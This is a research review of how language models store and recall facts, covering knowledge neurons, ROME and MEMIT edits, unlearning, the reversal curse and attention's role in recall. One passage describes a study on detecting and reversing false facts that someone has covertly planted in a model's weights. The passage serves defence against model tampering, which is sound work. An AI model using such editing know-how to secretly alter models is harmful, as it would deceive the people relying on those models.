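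They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When the training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. They then chose three groups for the models to forget and three to remember.

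They tested three unlearning methods and an "oracle" that knew which weights to change. They measured precision as the probability that a weight from the right set shows more sign of change than one outside it, so 0.5 means chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and the oracle scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle.

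In this case, a successful edit did not show where the facts were stored. SimNPO changed the model's answers as intended, but using the weights it changed to locate the addresses would have been little better than guessing. AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, was no more precise and was also the least effective at making the model forget.

To test whether the information was gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on data about other fictional people and then asked for each forgotten address 200 times. The oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the third method, leaked a large share of them, and SimNPO was in between. But for phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle.

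These results suggest that precise edits last longer, but the oracle also used a different training objective from the others. A stricter test would apply that objective to an equal number of the wrong weights. The planted facts are also artificial, because randomly scattered weights don't resemble an MLP layer or a neuron, and ordinary training doesn't confine a fact to 5% of a model. Boglioni and colleagues note that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized.

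How cleanly a fact can be removed also depends on how separate it is from the model's other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning methods the same and varies only the model. With all three methods tested, models that kept different pieces of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. If two facts share much of the same structure, knowing exactly where one is stored doesn't make it possible to remove it without harming the other.

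### Using edits to find facts

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) use an edit to search for the components related to a fact, rather than to confirm a location chosen in advance. They edit Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They map the features that contribute to the answer before and after the edit, using a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can affect all later layers. The features that disappear should relate to Paris and the new ones to Rome.

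Most of the changes were noise. Over 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the new map counted as having appeared, and 27.2% of those in the old map as having disappeared. To filter out the noise, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about similar subjects, which the edit shouldn't affect, and kept only features whose activations changed more than that. This left 14.0% as having appeared and 3.2% as having disappeared.

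Many of the top features make sense. In the Eiffel Tower example, a feature that responds to the Louvre disappeared, and features for the Roman legions and for Romulus and Remus appeared. To test whether such features affect the answer, the pair took 24 edits and activated or suppressed groups of the features in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% of newly appeared features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equally large group chosen only for its influence on the answer. For suppressing the old answer, the method was no better than this baseline, and after filtering it was worse (24.8 compared with 35.3).

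That second result is more relevant to finding where the old fact was stored, and it is discouraging. The pattern of changes suggests the same problem. In the Eiffel Tower example, new features appeared at the last token of the subject in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT edits. Some features in the edited range appeared in many unrelated edits, including one that appeared in 12 of 25. Friedman and Song suspect that these features reflect the act of editing rather than any fact. The features that disappeared were mostly at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 25, where the model prepares its answer. They would stop activating after any successful override, no matter which layer had supplied "Paris".

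The transcoder also adds uncertainty because it was trained on the unedited model. A measure of how well its features account for the model's computation fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts but hardly changed on prompts about similar subjects, so the map is least reliable where the edit has taken effect.

### Reading and reversing edits from the weights

If an edit overrides a fact, the old answer should still be somewhere in the model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that it usually is. They wanted to protect models against people who secretly insert false facts, so they assumed that a defender has the edited model but not the original weights, and doesn't know which fact was edited.

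Their method breaks the edited matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

It then drops the largest few pieces and keeps the rest. The table shows how often this brought back the model's original next word in a test of 310 ROME edits. The last column shows how often the model still gave the edited answer after losing 15 pieces.

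| Model | Nothing dropped | Largest piece dropped | Best result with up to 15 dropped | Still gives edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 0.3% | 32.3% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.7% | 31.9% | 62.9% | 24.5% |

Nobody gave the method the original answer, so that information must have survived in the edited model. This supports the override account, at least for most edits in the first three models, but it doesn't show where the information survived. The old fact could be in another layer, or in the edited matrix itself, alongside what the edit added.

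The success of the method also suggests that ROME doesn't store a fact the way training does. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited matrix points in nearly the same direction as the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. A single fact learned in training would hardly be the largest component of a matrix that holds so much else. Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone, with an accuracy of 99% for GPT-2 XL and 91% for Qwen2.5-7B. They attribute this to edits that make the new answer far too prominent.

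### Controls for an editing experiment

An edit is evidence of where a fact was stored only if equally optimized edits fail in other places. Experimenters should test places with the same number of weights and use the best edit they can find for each, since a fixed editing method may favor the chosen place. Testing one other place isn't enough, because several unrelated places may work equally well. Experimenters should also compare places separately for each fact, since averages over many facts can agree by coincidence.

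Limiting the size of the edit would make overriding harder. For example, the experimenter could require that the edited layer add no more to the residual stream than it normally does on similar prompts. Requiring the edit to erase the old answer instead of writing a new one isn't a substitute for this limit, because an addition can cancel "Seattle" as easily as it can promote "Paris". Ablating the chosen weights is a better complement, provided that the experimenter then tests for the fact in several formats and checks whether retraining the model on other erased facts brings it back.

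If the edit works along a single direction, the experimenter should also copy the whole layer's activity and see whether the effect persists. Removing the disconnected part of the direction can provide a useful warning, but the counterexample from Wu and colleagues shows that this test is not conclusive. A procedure should also be able to find facts that someone has planted in known weights before anyone trusts it to find facts whose location is unknown.

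## Do the located neurons and edits concern facts, or only wordings?

Controls like these can show that an intervention works in only one place, but not what is stored there. A group of neurons might hold a fact that the model uses however the question is worded, or it might only make a certain word more likely after certain other words. Niu and colleagues applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar, tested ROME on new kinds of rewording, and concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

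### Grammar neurons in BERT

BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence follows a rule of grammar and the other breaks it. In one of its tests, the missing word must agree with the noun just after it, so "Carl cures ___ horses" needs "those", not "that". BERT can solve this because it reads both sides of the blank. To find the neurons behind such answers, Niu's team used the attribution method that Dai and colleagues had applied to facts. They took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those", put each into 1,000 sentences, and kept the neurons that scored highly in many of them.

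The search found neuron 1,094 of layer 9 (counting from 0) for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It found neuron 2,096 of layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this", 75% of the combinations with "that" and none of the plural ones. BERT has 12 layers, so both neurons are in the upper part of the network, where the method also finds most neurons for facts. The team chose these two neurons by hand from a longer list, so the result is a little less tidy than it sounds. They left out a neuron in layer 11 that the search had found for about 90% of the singular combinations, partly because it also scored highly for a few plural ones.

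Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those", but also of "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron. Most singular words, such as "one" and "every", became more probable. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect. The two neurons are clearly related to grammatical number.

Yet suppressing the neurons rarely changed BERT's answer. It preferred the right word in 100% of the pairs before suppression and in 94.8% afterwards. In three variants of the test, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. Niu and colleagues argue that if a change in probability measures how much knowledge a neuron contains, these neurons contain too little to say that the knowledge is there.

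This measure is harsh because it only counts changes in which word is more probable. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.60 and "that" a probability of 0.01. An intervention could remove nine tenths of the first probability and "those" would still be more probable. So the 5.2-point drop is compatible with a large effect on probabilities. It does show that the rest of the network usually gets grammatical number right without these neurons, so they fail the test of necessity.

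The plural neuron also affects words that don't require a plural. Suppressing it made "scattered" less probable, although that word only tends to accompany plural nouns ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). The team found smaller effects of this kind on "any", "all" and "unified". They take this as evidence that the neuron follows the statistics of which words occur together instead of a grammatical rule. But things that are scattered are usually several, so a neuron that represented the idea of more than one thing would have the same effect. A language model also has to predict which words are likely, not just which are allowed, and "scattered" is more likely before a plural.

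### Does finding grammar there count against stored facts?

Niu and colleagues suggest that a single mechanism may handle facts and grammar, since the same method finds neurons for both in the same layers and with a similar degree of concentration. One of their measures of concentration avoids the adjustable thresholds of the original method. They scale each prompt's list of attribution scores to length 1, combine the $n$ lists into a matrix, and take its largest singular value $\sigma_1$:

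$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

The result is 1 if every prompt has the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are all at right angles to one another. In BERT, the eight grammar tests scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well within the range of 0.21 to 0.87 for factual relations. In GPT-2, the four tests that suit a left-to-right model scored between 0.15 and 0.24, below the lowest factual relation at 0.27. In Llama 2, the two ranges overlap again.

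Sharing layers is also weak evidence of a common mechanism, because each of those layers has thousands of neurons. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared the circuits, or sets of components that work together, behind five tasks that test the rules of language and five that test its use in the world. The circuits for the rule tasks overlapped only slightly with those for the use tasks, but they didn't overlap especially much with one another either. The study therefore supports neither a single mechanism for everything nor a separate region for grammar.

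If the same mechanism handled both facts and grammatical agreement, knowledge neurons would not be specific to facts, but they could still store them. A model has to learn from its training text that "those" goes with "horses", just as it has to learn that Baku is in Azerbaijan, and it could store both kinds of information in the same way.

The grammar result gives a stronger reason to doubt that a high attribution score indicates a stored fact. The blank itself doesn't show whether the noun is plural, so attention must bring information about "horses" there before the plural neuron responds. The neuron then uses this information to make certain words more likely. A neuron that scores highly for "Baku" may likewise make that name more likely after other components have determined which city the prompt requires.

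Another of the team's results fits this reading. When the blank is the noun instead of the word before it, the method finds roughly 30 neurons in BERT for each grammatical number, rather than one. The rule is the same, but the possible answers are many nouns instead of four short words. The method's results therefore seem to depend on which words the model has to produce, and not only on the information behind them.

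### Reversal and synonyms

Niu and colleagues proposed two tests of ROME edits that go beyond rephrasing the prompt. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also answer "Canada" when asked which country has Rome as its capital. If an edit changes who treats a toothache, it should also change who treats tooth pain.

In the reversal test, Niu and colleagues changed the completion of "The capital of Canada is" from Ottawa to Rome, then gave the model the prompt "Rome is the capital of". The edit passed if Canada was more probable than Italy. They made 703 edits of this kind and another 234 that started from the city, for example by making Ottawa the capital of Italy and then prompting the model for Italy's capital. For the synonym test, they made 568 edits to people's fields of work. After changing Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, for example, they checked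 whether the model gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" as a description of him. The table shows their results.

| Model | Test | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Synonym | 99.82% | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Reversal, edit starts from the city | 96.37% | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Reversal, edit starts from the country | 99.79% | 25.17% |
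| Llama 2 7B | Synonym | 100% | 58.36% |
| Llama 2 7B | Reversal, edit starts from the city | 100% | 33.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | Reversal, edit starts from the country | 100% | 33.64% |

The table has no scores for the unedited models, so it doesn't show how much of the last column is due to the edits. On CounterFact, GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer 22.2% of the time before editing. If the rate for capitals is similar, ROME had almost no effect in the reverse direction. The synonym scores probably reflect some carry-over from the edits, since an unedited model should usually prefer a person's true occupation.

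The reversal test also requires a change that the neighborhood score penalizes, because the edited subject is Canada but the model must change its answer about Rome. ROME's key comes from the word "Canada", which isn't in the prompt "Rome is the capital of", so the method would fail this test even if it had rewritten exactly the right entry in a memory that looks up capitals by country.

The toothache example is harder to reconcile with ROME's account, though it is only one example. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and for "odontalgia". If the middle layers received nearly the same vector for all three terms, the edit should have affected all of them. Apparently the key depended on the particular term. The synonym scores in the table don't measure this, because they come from rewording the answer, not the subject.

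In a third example, on grammar, the team used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The change carried over to "The authors near the dancers", but the model still continued "The pilots near the dancers" with "are". This shows that ROME didn't change the rule of agreement. However, ROME writes a statement about one subject, so it should leave the model's output for "the pilots" unchanged.

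### Unedited models also fail to reverse facts

Failure on the reversal test would count more against editing if ordinary training did better. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name came first in one set of 30 facts, and the description came first in another. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order.

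When a question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. In the opposite order, it scored 0.0% and 0.1%, and the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same data. Changing the model's size, adding more data and including other facts in both orders made no difference. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the problem is what training stores in the weights, not an inability to reason about the statement.

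Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 1,000 celebrities. It named their parents correctly 79% of the time. Given those same parents and asked for the famous child, it was right for only 33%, even with ten attempts per question. This is a less direct test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurs in the training data. Texts presumably introduce Tom Cruise and then name his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, far more often than they introduce her and then name him.

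A key-value memory would also recall facts in only one direction. An entry that responds to "Tom Cruise" and adds "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to the stream does nothing when "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is the input. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified transformer. When the model is trained on facts in one direction only, the block of weights that would lead from the answer back to the subject stays at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than the wrong ones. These weights are in attention, not an MLP layer, so one-way recall isn't evidence of which component stores a fact.

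ROME's low reversal scores show that one edit isn't enough to replace a fact like Canada's capital. GPT-2 XL's training data presumably linked Canada and Ottawa in both orders, so an editor has to change both. The scores don't show that an edited fact is shallower than a learned one, because a model that has learned a fact in one direction also does poorly on the reverse.

The curse isn't inevitable, since *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT doesn't have it. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, observe that it persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, and largely remedy it by also training on text in reverse order, with names left intact. However, *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't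 always follow from "A is B", so a method that reversed every statement would go too far. Of the 38 relations in ParaRel, only the two about capitals are one-to-one, which is why Niu's team used them.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) suggest that models that can reverse a fact don't store it once, in a form that works in both directions. They trained models to fill in masked words, showing most facts in both orders but some in only one. On invented celebrities, BERT-Large then correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions about the one-way facts, and Gemma 3 4B, trained with a related method, answered 45.0%. When the training never masked the first entity in a fact, so that the models never had to predict it, both scores fell to 0%. To reverse a fact, the model must therefore practice producing the entity that answers the reversed question,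 as well as read in both directions.

They then compared the neurons' activations when the model answered a question and its reverse. The two patterns weren't noticeably closer to each other than to the patterns for other facts, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell the shift from a fact to its reverse apart from shifts to other facts. They conclude that the models behave as if they stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries. This is plausible, but they measured the activations where the model was about to produce its answer, and the two questions have different answers. The activations would probably differ there even if both answers came from one shared record in earlier layers.

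### Neurons for queries

Paraphrases are a fairer test than reversal, because "The capital of China is" and "China's capital is" are clearly prompts for the same fact. The table, which uses only Dai and colleagues' attribution method, shows how Chen and colleagues sorted facts by consistency score, the share of a fact's neurons found for more than one wording. The last column uses a threshold set by an algorithm to split the scores into two groups as cleanly as possible.

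| Model | Consistent | Inconsistent | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts | Inconsistent, automatic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 59% |
| LLaMA2-7b | 40% | 60% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 79% |
| LLaMA3-8b | 16% | 84% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 77% |

Even the consistent facts have low scores, with only about a fifth of their neurons appearing for more than one wording. The split between consistent and inconsistent facts is also somewhat arbitrary. Chen's team reports that the two groups differ with overwhelming statistical significance, but it used the scores to define the groups, which guaranteed a difference in scores.

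The score can also be low when all the wordings share a neuron. Suppose the method finds four neurons for each of three wordings, and one neuron is on all three lists while the other nine are each on only one. The score is 1 in 10, even though one neuron matters for every wording. The original method compared paraphrases in order to discard neurons like the other nine.

To test whether such a core exists, Chen and colleagues suppressed and amplified different sets of neurons and measured the effect on the model's answer to one wording of the query. The neurons found for that wording had a strong effect. For inconsistent facts, the neurons common to all the other wordings had a much weaker one. They conclude that these neurons belong to the query, not the fact, and call this query localization. Elhelo and colleagues later found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, where the located components mattered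 for one question format and hardly at all for others.

The second half of their proposal is that attention selects which neurons a query will use. In each head, they weakened the attention to the tokens that receive the most. The query's own knowledge neurons became less active, while the other wordings' neurons and random neurons changed little. This fits the proposal, but it would also happen without any selection. A query's knowledge neurons are active because of the information attention brings to them, so weakening attention should affect them more than neurons that were already barely active.

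Their own editing method suggests that the split between facts and queries isn't absolute. It ranks neurons by

$$\beta_1 \mu - \beta_2 \sigma$$

where $\mu$ is a neuron's average attribution score across the wordings, $\sigma$ is how much the score varies, and the two $\beta$s are adjustable weights. This favors neurons that matter for every wording. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, erasing the selected neurons carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30, not far below the 0.40 for erasing the neurons of all wordings, and perplexity rose by only 9% instead of doubling. Chen and colleagues present this as support for query localization. It looks at least as much like evidence that many "inconsistent" facts do have some neurons in common across wordings, and that the plain score had buried them among the rest. But the erasures succeeded only about a third of the time even on the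 original wording, so these neurons are far from a complete store.

### Neurons shared across languages

Neurons that followed only wording shouldn't matter for the same fact in another language. In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that matter for the same fact across languages. The study comes from the same research group as query localization and uses a similar formula, which favors neurons with high, steady scores across paraphrases and then across languages. The team assembled 7,849 facts in seven languages, including English, Chinese, Finnish and Korean, with more than 170,000 queries. They found such neurons in four multilingual models, mostly in the last few layers. Suppressing these neurons generally made the right answer less probable in every language, and doubling their activations made it more probable.

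A neuron that helps to produce the Chinese, French and Hungarian names for Beijing can't depend on a particular string of English words, but it may not be specific to Beijing either. Using English prompts, Cao and colleagues tried to erase facts in LLaMA3-8b by setting the values of the located neurons to zero. On average across the seven languages, the edits succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 41% for random neurons. Only 10% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same, and 7% with random neurons, so zeroing either set of neurons seems to have done widespread damage. The results in the other three models were similar.

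Selecting neurons whose scores are steady across languages also favors neurons that matter for every fact, like the ones Balogh found regulating the output of GPT-2 Small. Some of the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B respond to misspelled names or to names in several scripts. The entity cells are better evidence that neurons follow more than wordings, because activating the wrong entity's cell almost never worked. However, they identify a person or place rather than a single fact about it.

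### The word "knowledge"

Part of this dispute is about what counts as knowledge. Niu and colleagues argue that what ROME changes has none of the properties that philosophers since Aristotle have associated with knowledge. One standard they apply is substitution *salva veritate*, which means that a true statement should stay true when a term is replaced with an equivalent one. An edited model fails this standard if its answer is "a lawyer" when asked who to see for a toothache but "a dentist" when asked who to see for tooth pain.

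People don't always meet this standard either. Someone can know that dentists treat toothaches without knowing that they treat odontalgia, because they don't know the second word. Philosophers since Frege have recognized that swapping equivalent terms can turn a true report of what a person believes into a false one. If the standard rules out MLP layers, it may also rule out a good deal of what people ordinarily call human knowledge. Dai and colleagues used "knowledge" much more loosely, for whatever helps BERT fill in a blank correctly, so it is hardly surprising that they found it in neurons. Niu's team could accept all their measurements and still object to calling what they found knowledge.

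Experiments can settle the disagreement about how many wordings, languages and directions of a fact a located part affects, and how many other facts it also affects. How broad the effect needs to be depends on the purpose. An editor who wants to correct the name of a country's prime minister may be satisfied if the new name appears in answers to ordinary questions about that country. Someone trying to delete a dangerous fact has to block every way the model can produce it, including in the reversed direction, whether or not what is deleted counts as knowledge.

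## What do attention and the other layers contribute to recalling a fact?

Most of the experiments described so far looked for facts in MLP layers. But the model gives its answer at the last token of the prompt, and only attention can bring information there from the subject. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how this information moves through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly. They describe recall in three steps: early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token, attention carries information about the relation to the end of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the attribute that fits the relation.

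### Blocking the route

Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to chosen positions by setting the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity, which makes their softmax weights zero. They blocked all the heads in nine neighboring layers of GPT-2 XL, or five of GPT-J, because information could otherwise reach the last token in the next layer. Causal tracing had found an early site at the subject and a late one at the end of the prompt, and this method shows in which layers information moves between them.

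Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The critical layers for the relation were lower, so information about the relation reaches the last token first. Information about the subject moved in the same range of layers whether the subject came before or after the relation.

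The 60% figure arises partly because these models depend heavily on the first token of a prompt, whatever it is. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token intact, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%.

In another test, the last token of the prompt could attend to only one token of the subject's name. The model usually kept its prediction when that was the name's final token, but the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50% to 100% when it was an earlier one.

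### What the subject's last token contains

To see what attention could extract there, Geva and colleagues read the state of the stream as a ranking of words, as earlier studies had done with the values of single neurons. They measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in a list of about 1,100 less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the name's embeddings in GPT-2 XL.

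They then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at this token to zero. Doing so in the early layers lowered the share by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This supports the claim that early MLP layers add information about the subject. It also shows that many layers are involved, not only the middle ones that Meng and colleagues emphasized.

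But the measure counts any word related to the subject, even if it doesn't correspond to a fact about the subject. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top words in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Oilers" and "Canucks", which he played for, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", which he didn't. A state that represented little more than "hockey player" would also score well, so the result doesn't show whether the early layers retrieve particular facts or mainly identify what kind of thing the subject is.

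### One prompt from start to finish

Geva and colleagues' main example is "Beats Music is owned by", which both models complete with "Apple". The MLP layers add words connected with the company to the state at "Music". One of the most active neurons there, in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, promotes "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". According to an analysis of gradients, the state at "owned" influences the answer only in the first few layers. After that, the state at "by" seems to have absorbed the relation. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the state at "by" to select "Apple" from the related words at "Music".

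To test this last step on all the prompts, the team checked whether the top word of an attention layer's output at the last token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer matched for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer matched for 31.3%. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention figure for GPT-2 XL to 30.2%.

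Attention does more here than copy the top-ranked token from the subject's state. When a layer extracted the answer, the answer ranked about 1,000th in that state on average, out of some 50,000 tokens. A few very low-ranked answers could account for much of that average, but the answer was clearly not always ranked first.

Attention heads may also store some facts in their weights. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the team found a head whose weights alone map a token of the subject's name to the answer. For example, one head maps "iPod" to "Apple". These mappings are some evidence against the view that only MLP layers store facts, but many of them are closer to educated guesses based on the name. The heads link "Sven" to "Swedish", "Hiro" to "Japanese" and "van" to "Amsterdam", so GPT-2 XL could place the theologian Philippus van Limborch in Amsterdam without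 storing any facts about him.

A transformer can use either attention or an MLP to select the answer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes hand-built networks in which the subject's vector contains the answers for all $R$ relations. An MLP can select the right one, using a number of neurons that grows in proportion to $R \log N$ for $N$ subjects. A layer with one attention head per relation and no MLP can also do this. Experiments are needed to determine which method a trained model uses, and the answer may depend on the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the range of possible answers to a relation predicts how strongly the relation's features concentrate in individual heads.

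### Partly right answers that add up

In the three-step account, attention picks one attribute out of many. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a messier process in Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They used a small, handwritten set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The stream at the last token is a sum of the outputs $o_c$ of all heads and MLP layers, so a word's score is approximately a sum too:

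$$\text{score}(w) \approx \sum_c e_w \cdot o_c$$

Here $e_w$ is the vector the model uses to score the word $w$. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so one can also calculate how much of its contribution comes from the subject and how much from the relation.

Some heads, called subject heads, read mainly the subject and promote its attributes even when the question is about something else. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Relation heads read mainly the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind, without favoring the correct one.

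Here is a made-up example for the prompt "The capital of Australia is".

| | Sydney | Canberra | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation head | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Mixed head | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 10 | 7 |

The subject head gives its highest score to Sydney, a famous Australian city, and the relation head gives its highest to London, a famous capital. Only Canberra gets a high score from both. If these are the only three words, Canberra's probability is 95%.

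The subject head and the relation head each give Canberra 3 points. Canberra still has a probability of 87% without the relation head, but it ties with London at 50% without the subject head. So the effect of an ablation depends on which other answers the remaining components promote, as well as on how much the removed component contributed to the answer.

The choice of rival answer matters in the same way when an experimenter measures the gap between two scores. The subject head adds 3 points to Canberra's lead over London, and the relation head subtracts 1. For Canberra's lead over Sydney, the subject head subtracts 1 and the relation head adds 3. Chughtai and colleagues point out that earlier studies of circuits often compared two answers of the same kind, such as two names, and so missed the components that make the model answer with a name. Tracing studies that compare "Paris" with "Rome"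 likewise miss the components that make the model answer with a city.

This account explains why wrong but related words rank highly among the model's predictions, but it covers only direct contributions to the final scores. A component that identifies the Colosseum at the subject's tokens, many layers earlier, may be essential without directly promoting any country. Some subject heads are also more selective than the components in the example, promoting the correct answer far more than other attributes.

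### An attempt to read the lookup neuron by neuron

If early MLP layers look up facts about a subject, it should be possible to work out how. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to do this for one narrow task in Pythia-2.8B, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players whose sport the model identified correctly.

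The Google DeepMind team first simplified the problem. Layers 0 and 1 bring the tokens of the name together at its last token, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the sport, and attention heads later carry it to the end of the prompt. One head in layer 16 does much of this. When the team replaced everything after that point with a classifier built from the head's weights and the model's vectors for the three sports, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The sport was readable with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards made little difference to the lookup, which narrowed the problem to five MLP layers.

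These layers can't just add up clues from the first name and the surname. For any score $f$ that is a sum of one term for each name,

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

If both real players get a basketball score of 1, at least one of the invented names must get 1 or more. To avoid this, the model has to respond to the combination of first and last name. A single ReLU neuron can do this. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to its input and a constant subtracts 1, it outputs 1 for the full name and 0 for either name alone.

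Google DeepMind's team tested three predictions of the simplest hypothesis, and all three failed. The hypothesis was that many neurons of this kind work in parallel, each responding to certain full names and adding all the facts about those athletes at once.

The first was that the five layers don't depend on one another, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance substantially, especially cutting those from layer 2. The second was that the same neurons matter for every fact about an athlete. When the team removed each neuron in turn and tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another, except for two facts whose answers were both years.

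The third prediction was that the neurons that pass the sport on to later heads combine the names themselves. To test it, the team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate parts would suggest:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other}) - E(\text{other, Jordan}) + E(\text{other, other})$$

Here $E$ is the neuron's average activation for names of each kind. The result is zero for a neuron that adds its responses to the two names, and positive for one that requires both. The typical neuron's non-linear function produced only about 23% of this positive value. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so most of the combining happened in earlier layers.

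A second hypothesis was that the first of these layers turn each name into a unique, essentially random code, and the later ones look up the code. If so, the sport should be unreadable in the coding layers and then appear suddenly, but it became readable gradually. The early layers also gave larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although random coding should treat them alike. A weaker version, in which the early layers do some of both, remains possible, mainly because it is hard to disprove.

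The team did find one fairly meaningful neuron, in layer 5, that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Setting it to its average activation raised the model's prediction error for baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responds to the word "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia. It adds some information of its own and also amplifies information that earlier layers have already found.

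The attempt stalled there, and the team's explanation is plausible. Knowing that one person plays basketball barely helps predict what another plays, so the model has to memorize each case, and it can do that without intermediate steps that researchers would recognize as meaningful. The 1,500 facts were also few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers, so many explanations could fit them. The failure to find structure is therefore weaker evidence than the failed predictions.

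The result for Michael Jordan seems to conflict with Yona and colleagues' finding that suppressing the Obama entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B affected recall of facts about him in general. This may be because the studies used different models and interventions, since multiplying an activation by −3 is much more drastic than setting it to its average. Pythia-2.8B might also have entity cells for some people but not for Jordan. The evidence isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

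### Several routes through the layers

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examines which layers have to process the subject in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each.

First, they froze the state at the subject's tokens after a given layer and fed that same state to all later layers. On average, the model still gave the right answer when they froze the state after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. The subject needs little processing after that, although the rest of the prompt continues through all the layers.

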